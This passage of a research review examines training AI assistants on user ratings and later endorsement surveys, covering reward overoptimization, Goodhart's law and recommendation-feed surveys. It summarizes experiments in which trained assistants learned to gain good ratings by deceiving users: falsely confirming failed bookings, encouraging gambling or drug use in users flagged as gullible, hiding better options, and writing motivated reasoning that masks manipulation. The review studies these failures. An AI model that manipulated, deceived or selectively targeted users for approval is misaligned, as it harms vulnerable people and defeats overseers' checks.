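The result reverses if the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit. True value then grows without limit as the developer loosens the penalty. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the tails determine whether over-optimizing a measure is useless or harmful.

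Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. An endorsement survey has additional protection because its answers are limited to "glad" or "not glad", and a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. The bound doesn't prevent ordinary failures like the one in that A/B test, where the answers were also yes or no. Kwa and colleagues also say the independence assumption seems to fail in practice. It would fail for the study assistant if time spent on reassurance left less time for practice.

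### Stopping before the benefit falls

If benefit rises before it falls, a developer could try to stop optimizing before the fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested for this pattern in small simulated environments, such as grids with rewards and hazards, where they could calculate the true reward. As they optimized imperfect proxies more strongly, true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments.

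The paper explains this geometrically. It represents an agent's behaviour by how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and the possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the agent through this solid towards higher proxy reward. True reward also rises at first if the two rewards point less than 90 degrees apart. When the agent reaches a face, it has to move along it, which may lower the true reward. The study assistant reaches such a face when a session is full. Until then, it can add both practice and encouragement by cutting idle chat, but afterwards more encouragement leaves less time for practice.

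Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop training. The developer sets an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, then stops once the proxy gains too little for each unit of change in behaviour. The rule prevented the drop in every experiment. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to work for every true reward that the bound allows. The guarantee fails if the actual angle is larger than the bound. The study assistant's developer could estimate the angle from exam results, but this requires a measure of benefit besides endorsement.

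### How much the feedback can support

Gao and colleagues found that more feedback helped but couldn't find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a developer has $C$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of $K$, the greatest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log C,\; K\}}.$$

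Once $K$ exceeds $\log C$, the comparisons contain too little information to support further optimization. Because the limit is logarithmic, adding data raises it slowly. Doubling the gain achievable with 100 comparisons, for example, takes 100 million. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using best-of-$n$ and an idealized form of reinforcement learning, with up to 300,000 comparisons judged by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. The formula fit well, although a plain logarithm fit about as well for the smallest proxy.

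Their result exposes a weakness of later surveys. A popular chat product can collect a huge number of thumbs ratings, but only 400 students answer the day-30 question. Even if each later answer is a better guide to benefit, 400 of them can't support much optimization.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters by reinforcement learning with a standard KL penalty. They found that true quality, which they measured by averaging the scores of two larger reward models, levelled off instead of collapsing. Their *capture index* is 1 minus the ratio of true gain to proxy gain, and the trained models ended between 0.41 and 0.66. In the table for the 32 versions, the index is 0.5 and 0.8 in the first two rows and about 1.4 in the last, where benefit falls.

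In one run, the index climbed from 0.07 early in training to 0.39 at the end, whereas in the normal model it stays the same however hard the developer selects. So even if nearly all the gain in a short trial is real, the same may not be true of a longer run.

The distortions also depended on the reward model. One favoured confident detail, and models trained with it invented facts about nonexistent things such as laws and novels in 97% to 100% of tests. Another favoured displays of diligence, and models trained with it left 67% or 98% of factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Sycophancy didn't increase, because neither reward model scored it higher. Wang and colleagues expect it to increase if the reward favours agreement, as students' own answers might.

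The levelling off depends on how strong the penalty is. True quality fell more when Wang and colleagues loosened the penalty in an exploratory run. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that, for an optimally trained model, the effect of an imperfect proxy grows exponentially as the penalty loosens.

Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh feedback. If they divide the same total distance into $k$ rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$, so each additional round helps less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same diminishing returns. Fresh answers correct a reward model that has stopped predicting what students say, but they don't help if the assistant has lowered the students' standards.

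### Monitoring metric or training reward

The best argument for never training on endorsement is that a score that hasn't been optimized can reveal when an optimized one has failed. Suppose the developer chooses among 32 versions by thumbs ratings, whose distortion has a standard deviation of 2 and doesn't reduce benefit. The winner's rating rises by 4.63. If the survey's distortion is independent of the ratings' distortion, endorsement rises by only 0.93 on average, which is exactly the gain in benefit. Endorsement is then a *holdout measure*, which the developer keeps out of training and version choice to check the optimized score. Once the developer also selects on endorsement, its rise no longer gives that estimate of the gain in benefit. Endorsement also isn't an independent check if flattery raises both scores.

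Monitoring a score is useful only if the developer acts on it, which means using it to choose between versions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. One such choice applies little optimization pressure, but the pressure accumulates over repeated choices, even if everyone still calls the score a monitoring metric. The better of two versions scores 0.56 standard deviations above average, so four choices in a row add up to 2.26, slightly more than one choice among 32. This assumes that each new pair builds on the last winner and varies as much as the original versions did. Real updates probably vary less, but a company may make many of them. With the harmful distortion in the table's last row, twelve such choices would raise the score by 12.2 and lower benefit by 4.7.

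The developer could reduce the optimization pressure by using the survey only as a veto, rejecting the lower-scoring half of the versions and choosing among the rest on grounds unrelated to the score. This would cut the loss in the table's last row from 1.44 units of benefit to 0.55, but it would also cut the gain in the first row from 1.46 to 0.56.

The argument for giving later endorsement a small or capped weight in training is that different measures have different errors. Suppose thumbs ratings and later endorsement each have harmless distortions with a standard deviation of 2. If the distortions are independent, choosing by the average of the two scores raises benefit by 1.20, compared with 0.93 for either score alone. The cap also stops a rise in endorsement from outweighing a large loss of accuracy. But averaging the scores gains nothing if the same flattery raises both equally.

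A small weight isn't automatically safe either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a toy model that starts with a true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates outputs that are initially rare, a method that can make only limited adjustments raises the true reward to 0.60, while unrestricted selection raises it at first and then lowers it toward 0.10. When the proxy overrates an output that is already common, the limited method lowers the true reward to 0.04. Language models already produce plenty of praise, so if the survey overrates praise, even light optimization may increase it.

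One argument for making endorsement a full training reward is that developers already train on thumbs ratings, whose weakness is visible in Sharma and colleagues' data. If the distortion has a standard deviation of 2 in immediate ratings but 1 in later answers, switching to later answers raises the gain in benefit from 0.93 to 1.46. On these numbers, rejecting endorsement because it is imperfect would leave students with an assistant trained on a less accurate reward.

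But immediate ratings could turn out to work better. Surveying students a month later gives the assistant time to change their standards, and an incentive to do so, as Carroll and colleagues described. Having few survey answers to train on would also make the reward model easier to exploit. When Wang and colleagues chose the best of 64 responses, the capture index averaged 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000.

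The choice therefore depends on how large the survey's distortion is, whether it is independent of the distortion in thumbs ratings, and whether it reduces the benefit to students. The language-model experiments above can't answer these questions, because they used automated judges and scored single responses. Until a developer has measured all three, it is safer to use endorsement to monitor the assistant and block releases than to train on it. Wrongly blocking a release deprives students of one improvement, whereas training on a mistaken reward reinforces the same error over many updates and removes an independent way to notice it.

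Training on endorsement is easier to defend if the developer also measures how much some students benefit. Wang and colleagues did something similar, checking randomly chosen training responses against the true score and penalizing those the proxy had overrated. Without checks, automated judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 67% of the time. Checking 20% of responses with mild penalties raised this to 71%, while checking 2% with penalties ten times as heavy barely helped. For the study assistant, the equivalent would be to collect exam results from a random fifth of the students, including those who never answered the survey.

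## Training experiments with simulated users

The models in the overoptimization experiments had no user to influence. To test whether an assistant learns to exploit the person who rates it, researchers need to include that person in the training, and so far they have mostly used simulated users. Assistants trained on simulated users' immediate feedback learned to lie to them and encourage their addictions. When simulated users saw an outcome before rating the assistants, the assistants learned to be much more truthful.

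### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a developer trains an assistant on ratings from its users instead of from paid annotators. Developers have good reason to use these ratings, which are free and can help an assistant adapt to individual people. All the ratings in these experiments were immediate feedback from conversations in which the assistant replied only once or twice.

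The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. They trained it with *Kahneman–Tversky Optimization* (KTO), which learns from single responses labelled good or bad. Most preference training needs two responses to the same prompt, but a user who clicks thumbs-up has normally seen only one. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The current model talks to simulated users.
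2. Another language model takes the user's perspective and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The software labels the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and discards the rest.
4. KTO makes replies like those in the thumbs-up group more likely and replies like those in the other group less likely.

The next round then starts with the new model. Most runs used 160 conversations per environment in each round, which gives about ten thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down.

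Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, enough that the assistant never saw the same one twice. They covered four environments:

- In *therapy-talk*, a user describes a temptation, such as gambling, drinking or theft.
- In *booking-assistance*, a user wants to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking tool returns an error, which the user can't see.
- In *action-advice*, a user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking or neglecting medication, then decides and tells the assistant how it went.
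- In *political-questions*, a user with strong political views asks about a divisive issue.

At first, every simulated user was *gameable*, meaning the assistant could get a good rating through harmful behaviour. Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some action-advice cases. Within a few rounds it began to behave harmfully, and its behaviour became more extreme as training continued.

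In therapy-talk, one user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, wanted approval for taking medicine from work and selling it. The trained model called her plan clever and told her how to avoid getting caught. In booking-assistance, the model claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk users out of their trips. In action-advice, it left out the dangers of what users were considering, which made them much more likely to go ahead. In political-questions, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

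The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. A training method that learns only from the best-rated conversations also produced similar results, although it was slower and less reliable. The problem therefore isn't specific to KTO or to one model.

### How much the simulation built in

Williams and colleagues wrote the users' preferences into the simulation. In the overspending scenarios, they told the rating model that a gameable user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. In booking-assistance, they told the rating model that the user didn't like errors, and told the assistant that the user wouldn't know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it. In action-advice, users who took the harmful action had a good experience.

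The researchers acknowledge that constant booking errors and pleasant results from harmful actions are unrealistic. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it would. Developers therefore can't use the experiments to estimate how many real users would reward such behaviour.

But the experiments do show how easily training can find this behavior. Nobody showed the model examples of lying, and KTO could discover better-rated replies only through random variation in the model's own replies. The highest-rated replies often conflicted with the model's safety training, which might have kept it from ever producing them. Training could evidently start from small differences between mostly harmless replies, and each round built on the last.

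Williams and colleagues call much of this behaviour *feedback gaming* and keep the word "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to the user. The simulated gambler, for example, wanted encouragement before the conversation began, and the assistant only learned to supply it. The false booking confirmations are closer to tampering, because the assistant gets a good rating by changing what the user believes.

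### Targeting 2% of users

Many people who seek help with an addiction would give a bad rating to a therapist who encouraged it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated therapy-talk with a mixture of gameable and non-gameable users. The non-gameable users gave good ratings when the assistant advised them against the harmful behaviour. The assistant also saw notes on each user, which described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and non-gameable users as independent.

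Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one comparison, a model trained with 10% gameable users responded to a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and asked whether a small dose would help him through the week. The model told him to take the drug when the notes described him as heavily dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but suggested exercise and meditation when they described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family.

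A calculation shows why training favours selective behaviour. Suppose encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 5 points and lowers anyone else's by 5. If 2% of users are gameable, encouraging everyone lowers the average rating by 4.8 points, while encouraging only the gameable users raises it by 0.1. The average gain is small, but encouragement still raises the reward by the full 5 points in each conversation with a gameable user.

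Notes that call someone gullible make the target obvious, so the researchers also tried other clues. Half the users in these experiments were gameable.

| How gameable users differed | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|
| Their notes suggested that they liked red instead of blue | To target them, faster than with notes about gullibility |
| Their messages made it fairly clear | To target them, faster than with notes about gullibility |
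| Their messages gave only faint clues | To target them if it had two turns, but it struggled with one |
| Their opening situations were identical to other users' | To behave harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and 20% with others |

The colour experiment suggests that the assistant's clue doesn't have to relate to vulnerability. Williams and colleagues suspect that notes about gullibility may even have slowed learning by making the model more careful. With a real study assistant, the clue might be a phrase that anxious students tend to use in their first message.

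Targeting is hard to spot in a small sample of transcripts or in an average score. If 2% of students are gameable and a developer reads one transcript from each of 50 random students, there is a 36% chance that none of them is gameable. If 2% of the survey's 400 respondents switch from regretting their month to being glad of it, the score rises by 2 points, less than the typical chance difference between two versions.

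Public benchmarks didn't reveal it either. Williams and colleagues ran one test of toxic language and two of sycophancy, including one that checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy-talk model trained with 2% gameable users matched the original model's scores.

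But some harmful behaviour carried over to new situations. For example, a model trained only on action-advice consistently lied about bookings. The researchers conclude that developers should inspect conversations like those used in training, because generic test questions may lack the cues that trigger the behaviour.

### Why safety data and filters fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety data into every round of training. This had little effect on harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, even when safety data made up to 75% of the total. But it did improve scores on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those would have thought the model was getting safer. One plausible explanation is that the model learned how to behave in general from the safety examples, but also learned from the users' ratings to make exceptions for certain people.

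They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto harmful ones before they could be used in training. They tried a simple yes-or-no question, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale that vetoed anything above 2. In another version, they used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every environment.

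In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that passed. If users prefer replies that score 1.9 for harm to replies that score 1.2, training on their ratings pushes the model towards the limit of 2. Its replies vary, so many will then exceed the limit. The filter keeps those replies out of the training data, but the model can still produce them for users.

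In the booking-assistance task, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had gone through. The model instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini often failed to filter this out, although the researchers had told it that users couldn't see errors and that hiding errors was deceptive.

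A later survey would probably catch the deception that the filter removed, but could easily miss the one that remained. A traveller with a false confirmation finds out at the airport, if not before, and would probably say afterwards that she regretted relying on the assistant. A traveller who was talked out of her trip may never learn of the error, and may even be grateful for the advice.

A more capable judge than GPT-4o-mini would probably detect more of the steering, but it might help less in therapy-talk, where the filter already detected most of the harmful conversations.

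Reading the model's reasoning wouldn't reliably solve the problem either. The researchers asked trained models to write out their reasoning before replying, which the models hadn't done in training. The models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although they often wrote that they would manipulate or deceive the user for that purpose. In an extreme test, thousands of doctors were certain, according to the notes, that methamphetamine would kill the user, but only 1 of 20 responses advised him not to take it. Williams and colleagues call these justifications *RL-induced motivated reasoning*, and caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its reply.

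### A disputed experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training on human feedback made models better at fooling real people, who might be harder to fool than simulated ones. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked 45 people to judge whether the results were correct, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. These people were paid evaluators, not users, and they gave their judgments immediately.

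Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while accuracy barely changed. With one reward model, evaluators judged 65% of wrong answers about passages to be correct, up from 41%. They accepted 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests.

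Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later reviewed the original paper's code. They concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, and might account for much of the result. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They call this corrective evidence partial but think the bugs alone cast doubt on the original conclusions.

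This also weakens the case for applying the simulated-user results to real people. Williams and colleagues tested no real users and cited the human study by Wen and colleagues as making their own findings more credible. Micah Carroll, one of the critics, co-led the simulated-user experiments, so the critique undercuts support for his own earlier work. The human study is mainly of historical interest until someone repeats it with the bugs fixed.

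### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, make the strongest experimental case for asking users to rate advice later. They observe that advice is useful because of what happens when someone acts on it. A user who rates advice as soon as she gets it has to predict what will happen, and the assistant has just influenced her prediction. Training on her rating therefore rewards the assistant for making her too optimistic.

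The paper compares two ways to value a conversation:

$$\overrightarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z; \theta)\big], \qquad \overleftarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[EU(s, z; \theta)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. The variable $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and $\theta$ represents her preferences. $EU$ is the utility she can expect, given what she will do next. The *foresight value*, $\overrightarrow{V}$, averages $EU$ over her beliefs about the world, $b$. The *hindsight value*, $\overleftarrow{V}$, averages $EU$ over $P$, the probability distribution from a *world model* that simulates outcomes without relying on what the assistant said.

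If the assistant falsely claims that the television has 8K resolution, the foresight value rises because the customer believes it. The claim can change the hindsight value only by changing what she does next, and that value falls if she buys the wrong television. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the world model is inaccurate, because what the assistant tells the customer can't affect the model's errors.

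They also prove a result about how long to wait. Their evaluator compares two courses of events and usually prefers the better one, more reliably when the difference is large. If she has seen $N$ steps of the outcome, the difference in value she sees is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

The rewards at each step lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and $\gamma$ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. For daily rewards between 0 and 1 and a $\gamma$ of 0.9, waiting 30 days reduces the maximum error from 9 to 0.38. With a $\gamma$ of 0.99, which gives the distant future much more weight, the maximum error falls only from 99 to 73. A survey after a month is therefore much more informative about help with next week's exam than about help with concepts the student will need for years.

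### Training shopping advisers

Liang and colleagues tested the idea by training assistants to recommend products, restaurants and online courses. A simulated customer chose one of three options or none. The assistant could see the price and eight features of each option, but the customer had to ask about the features. A listing could also leave a feature unspecified, which gave the assistant an incentive to make something up.

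Because the researchers had invented the options, they could calculate how well each choice served the customer. They defined the customer's true utility as

- 0 if she chose nothing
- −1 if her choice lacked the feature she required
- the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price she paid, if her choice had that feature.

In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Two models were suitable. Buying the $1,438 one would give a utility of 1, and buying the $1,860 one would give 0.77. The assistant trained on immediate feedback instead recommended a $1,010 television whose listing didn't specify the resolution, and falsely said it was 8K. The customer bought it.

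The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers. For each type of advice, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons in which a customer chose the better of two assistants. With immediate feedback, the customer chose right after the conversations, while with *partial hindsight*, the customer first learned limited information about the outcome, such as whether the purchase met their requirement.

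The table shows the final results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task. PPO is a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model, and DPO trains directly on comparisons. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

| Method | Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
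| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell sharply. By the end, customers would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility rose together. The same contrast appeared in the restaurant and course tasks. Hindsight also helped when the assistant's own small model simulated the outcomes, with a true utility of 0.12 under PPO instead of 0.18.

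The effects extended beyond shopping, even though the researchers had trained Llama-3-8B only on shopping conversations. On a test of whether models can recognize made-up answers to questions, it scored 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after training on hindsight feedback.

Partial hindsight can fail to reveal that a user was misled about an option she didn't choose. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which both a $770 model and a $950 model had. The assistant trained with partial hindsight told her that only the $950 model was suitable, so she bought it. She had no reason for regret when she found that it had adjustable racks, because she didn't know that the cheaper model had them too.

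A student answering a 30-day survey can't see the alternatives to the help she received, so an assistant could give her adequate help, hide better options, and still get a good rating.

### A study of regret with real shoppers

Liang and colleagues also tested the shopping assistants on 200 people recruited online. Half used a Llama-3-8B model trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Each participant had a feature to look for, asked about the products and decided whether to buy one. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5, and buyers then learned whether their product had the required feature. Everyone then rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return their product. The researchers used the returns to calculate a regret rate.

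| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers gave the two assistants almost the same ratings before the outcome, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more truthful assistant. After the outcome, customers rated the more truthful assistant clearly higher than the other. Across individual customers, immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the more truthful assistant but not for the less truthful one.

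The study is good evidence that people change their minds when they learn that an assistant misled them. But participants typically took only about five minutes, and the assistants' answers were written in advance. The purchases were imaginary, and the researchers told participants the truth instead of leaving them to discover it. Returning a product is also easier than admitting that a month of studying went badly. The models had already been trained, and participants' ratings weren't used to train them further.

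Liang and colleagues checked the simulated customers by asking 30 people to compare two assistants in each of ten situations. The simulated customer agreed with the majority all ten times. That is encouraging, but a simulation that agreed only 74% of the time would have a 5% chance of matching all ten. The situations also had a clear right answer, unlike the question of whether a month with a study assistant was worthwhile.

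### Why the results don't contradict each other

Both groups found that training on immediate feedback can make simulated users happier while serving them worse. Liang and colleagues showed that learning the outcome can correct users' false expectations. Williams and colleagues didn't test that remedy; their therapy-talk users rated the assistant before they could relapse or lose money, and their booking customers rated it before finding out that they had no reservation.

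The benefit of hindsight depends on which outcome the user sees. Action-advice users reported back after acting, but the simulation gave them only the pleasant part of the experience. Someone surveyed after enjoying a first evening of online gambling may sincerely endorse the advice to try it, which would reward the assistant, but they might not endorse it after several months of losses.

In RLHS, the user's standards also stay the same in hindsight. The foresight and hindsight formulas use the same preferences, $\theta$, and the shopping customer still needs 8K resolution after talking to the assistant. A study assistant, however, might change what the student considers a good result. In the hypothetical cases below, she says she is glad if her grade is at least the one she would be content with. If she hasn't taken the exam yet, she judges by the grade she expects.

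| Assistant | Expected grade | Actual grade | Content with | Answer before the exam | Answer after the exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60 | 60 | 65 | Regret | Regret |
| Makes false promises | 75 | 55 | 65 | Glad | Regret |
| Lowers her standards | 55 | 55 | 50 | Glad | Glad |

Asking the student to rate the assistant after her exam exposes an assistant that made false promises, but not one that lowered her standards. She still rates that assistant higher than the honest one, even though she learned less. Showing her the correct grade can't fix this, because she already knows it.

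Memory could cause a similar problem. In RLHS, evaluators consider both the conversation and the outcome, and the real shoppers did so within minutes. A student asked on day 30 may have forgotten that the assistant told her to skip a chapter that was on the exam. If the assistant has since told her that the exam was unusually hard, she may blame the exam for her grade. RLHS doesn't test an assistant that has weeks to influence how someone remembers and explains an outcome.

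### Longer conversations, real users and stronger models

Williams and colleagues tried training over longer conversations, with up to ten steps, but the training became unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase much compared with one or two steps. They attributed this to their training method, and expected better methods to make manipulation more effective over longer periods. Their result therefore neither confirms nor rules out that rewarding a later answer would teach an assistant to manipulate users over many sessions.

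More recent work has continued to use simulated users, and El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, write that a growing body of research finds substantial promise in optimizing language models with them. Simulation lets researchers run thousands of conversations without exposing anyone to harm. For later surveys, though, a simulated student would need to forget things, revise her standards and sometimes ignore the survey, as real students do. The simulated users in these experiments had their tastes written into their instructions.

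*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with real people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India on public policy, finance and health. The researchers measured the model's manipulative behaviour and changes in participants' beliefs and decisions, some of which had real stakes. Such experiments can show how strongly a model influences people, but not whether training on their later answers would make it more manipulative.

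The assistants that Williams, Liang and their colleagues trained had at most 27 billion parameters and are far weaker than today's leading models. A stronger model could work out better what a particular user will reward. It could also be better at giving real help, and so have less to gain from manipulation. Stronger judges could also catch more of the harmful conversations. The experiments don't show which of these effects would be largest.

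None of these experiments trained an assistant on answers that real users gave days or weeks later. The shopping study came closest, but its participants reconsidered an imaginary purchase within minutes, and they did so after training had ended.

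## Feeds and assistants already tuned to what users say

Simulated users can show what training on ratings might do, but companies have also optimized products for real people's reactions, first in recommendation feeds and more recently in AI assistants. Most of the companies' records concern immediate feedback, and none comes from a randomized test of using a later survey as a training reward. But they show which behaviors the products learned from feedback and how staff noticed them.

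### How a feed ranks by survey answers

A feed such as YouTube's home page has far more to show than anyone could watch, so software ranks the candidates. For each one, it predicts how likely the user is to click, comment and so on, multiplies each prediction by a weight, and adds up the results. Survey answers can enter the sum as one more prediction:

$$\text{score} = w_1\,p(\text{click}) + w_2\,p(\text{comment}) + w_3\,p(\text{worth your time}) + \cdots$$

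The last term is the probability that this user would call the post worth her time if the platform asked her. Platforms ask only a small random sample of users, then train a model on their answers to predict what everyone else would say.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a daylong workshop with 18 participants from industry and research, along with public posts and leaked documents. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using item-level surveys, which ask users about a single post or video. YouTube predicts how satisfied each user would say they were with a video, and Facebook predicts whether people would call a post "worth your time" or inspirational.

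The study assistant's developer would do much the same by training a reward model on day-30 answers. Results from the feeds give some idea of how accurate that model would be. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. Some of the remaining variation is probably noise, since the same person might answer differently an hour later.

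Even a weak prediction helps a feed, because the feed chooses from so many posts. If predictions and answers are normally distributed, the factor of 2.07 for picking the best of 32 applies here too, so users would rate the post with the highest prediction about 0.2 × 2.07 = 0.41 standard deviations above average. This assumes that the posts stay the same, but people who make videos for a living will learn what the feed promotes.

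The wording of the question also matters. Several workshop participants had got significantly different answers when they asked whether a post made the user angry than when they asked whether it would make *people* angry. They also found it hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is such a low bar that it barely separates somewhat worthwhile posts from very worthwhile ones. One YouTube survey therefore offered mostly superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding". A developer who asks students whether they are glad they used an app could have the same trouble. If 95% say yes to every version, the score barely distinguishes good versions from better ones.

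In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. This is encouraging because the survey didn't ask about misinformation. Answers to another question, whether a post was "good for the world", are harder to interpret. According to former employees, Facebook chose that question because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the correlation isn't independent evidence that users' answers track quality. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. An assistant's developer could likewise try several regret questions and keep the one that favours the version it already wanted to release.

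### Surveys of the whole experience

A 30-day endorsement survey most resembles what Cunningham and colleagues call a *user-level survey*, which asks about the platform as a whole or about a recent period. Meta, for example, asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had seen bullying, misinformation and other problems in the previous seven days. Ranking changes can often shift reports of such specific experiences.

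Overall satisfaction is much harder to shift. In 2018, Facebook changed its feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. A comparison with users who still had the old ranking found that the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction had risen by 0.5%. A Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. An internal document from 2020 described measures of sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

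Across platforms, even large changes to the ranking typically moved broad measures such as wellbeing and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A test needs about 6,300 answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. With 400 answers per version, the study assistant's developer could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.2 standard deviations, or 9 percentage points on a score near 70%.

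Feeds may still affect wellbeing despite these null results, because an average can hide a large effect on a few people and experiments on individual users miss changes in what everyone posts. An assistant that talks to a student every day might also affect her more than the order of posts in a feed does. But the results explain why platforms that care about overall satisfaction still use predictions about single posts in their rankings. Users' answers about single posts are plentiful and shift when the feed changes. A developer with a noisy monthly survey would also be tempted to optimize for a quicker measure that predicts the survey's results.

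Timing is another obstacle. Platforms typically run launch tests for one or two weeks, so a 30-day answer would arrive after the decision. They sometimes also withhold new features from some users for much longer, and these longer tests can reverse the early result. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer safeguards against clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and were shown about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group.

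Both companies measured use rather than benefit. Still, their results support waiting before judging a change, and suggest that 30 days may be too short, because Facebook's comparison still favoured the worse feed after a month.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar gap on Twitter between what users engage with and what they say they like.

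The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and had them install a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed participants both sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The answers are immediate stated preferences, not later endorsements.

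The table gives the differences between the engagement-based tweets and the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Feeling towards their own political out-group after reading | −0.17 |

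Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with engagement-based ranking. Yet users wanted the political tweets in that ranking less than the ones a list of recent posts would have shown them.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that optimizes for stated preferences. From the roughly twenty tweets each participant had judged, they kept the ten she most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-based one, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the participant's political opponents and hostility towards her own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The two feeds also didn't differ significantly in how their tweets made participants feel about either side.

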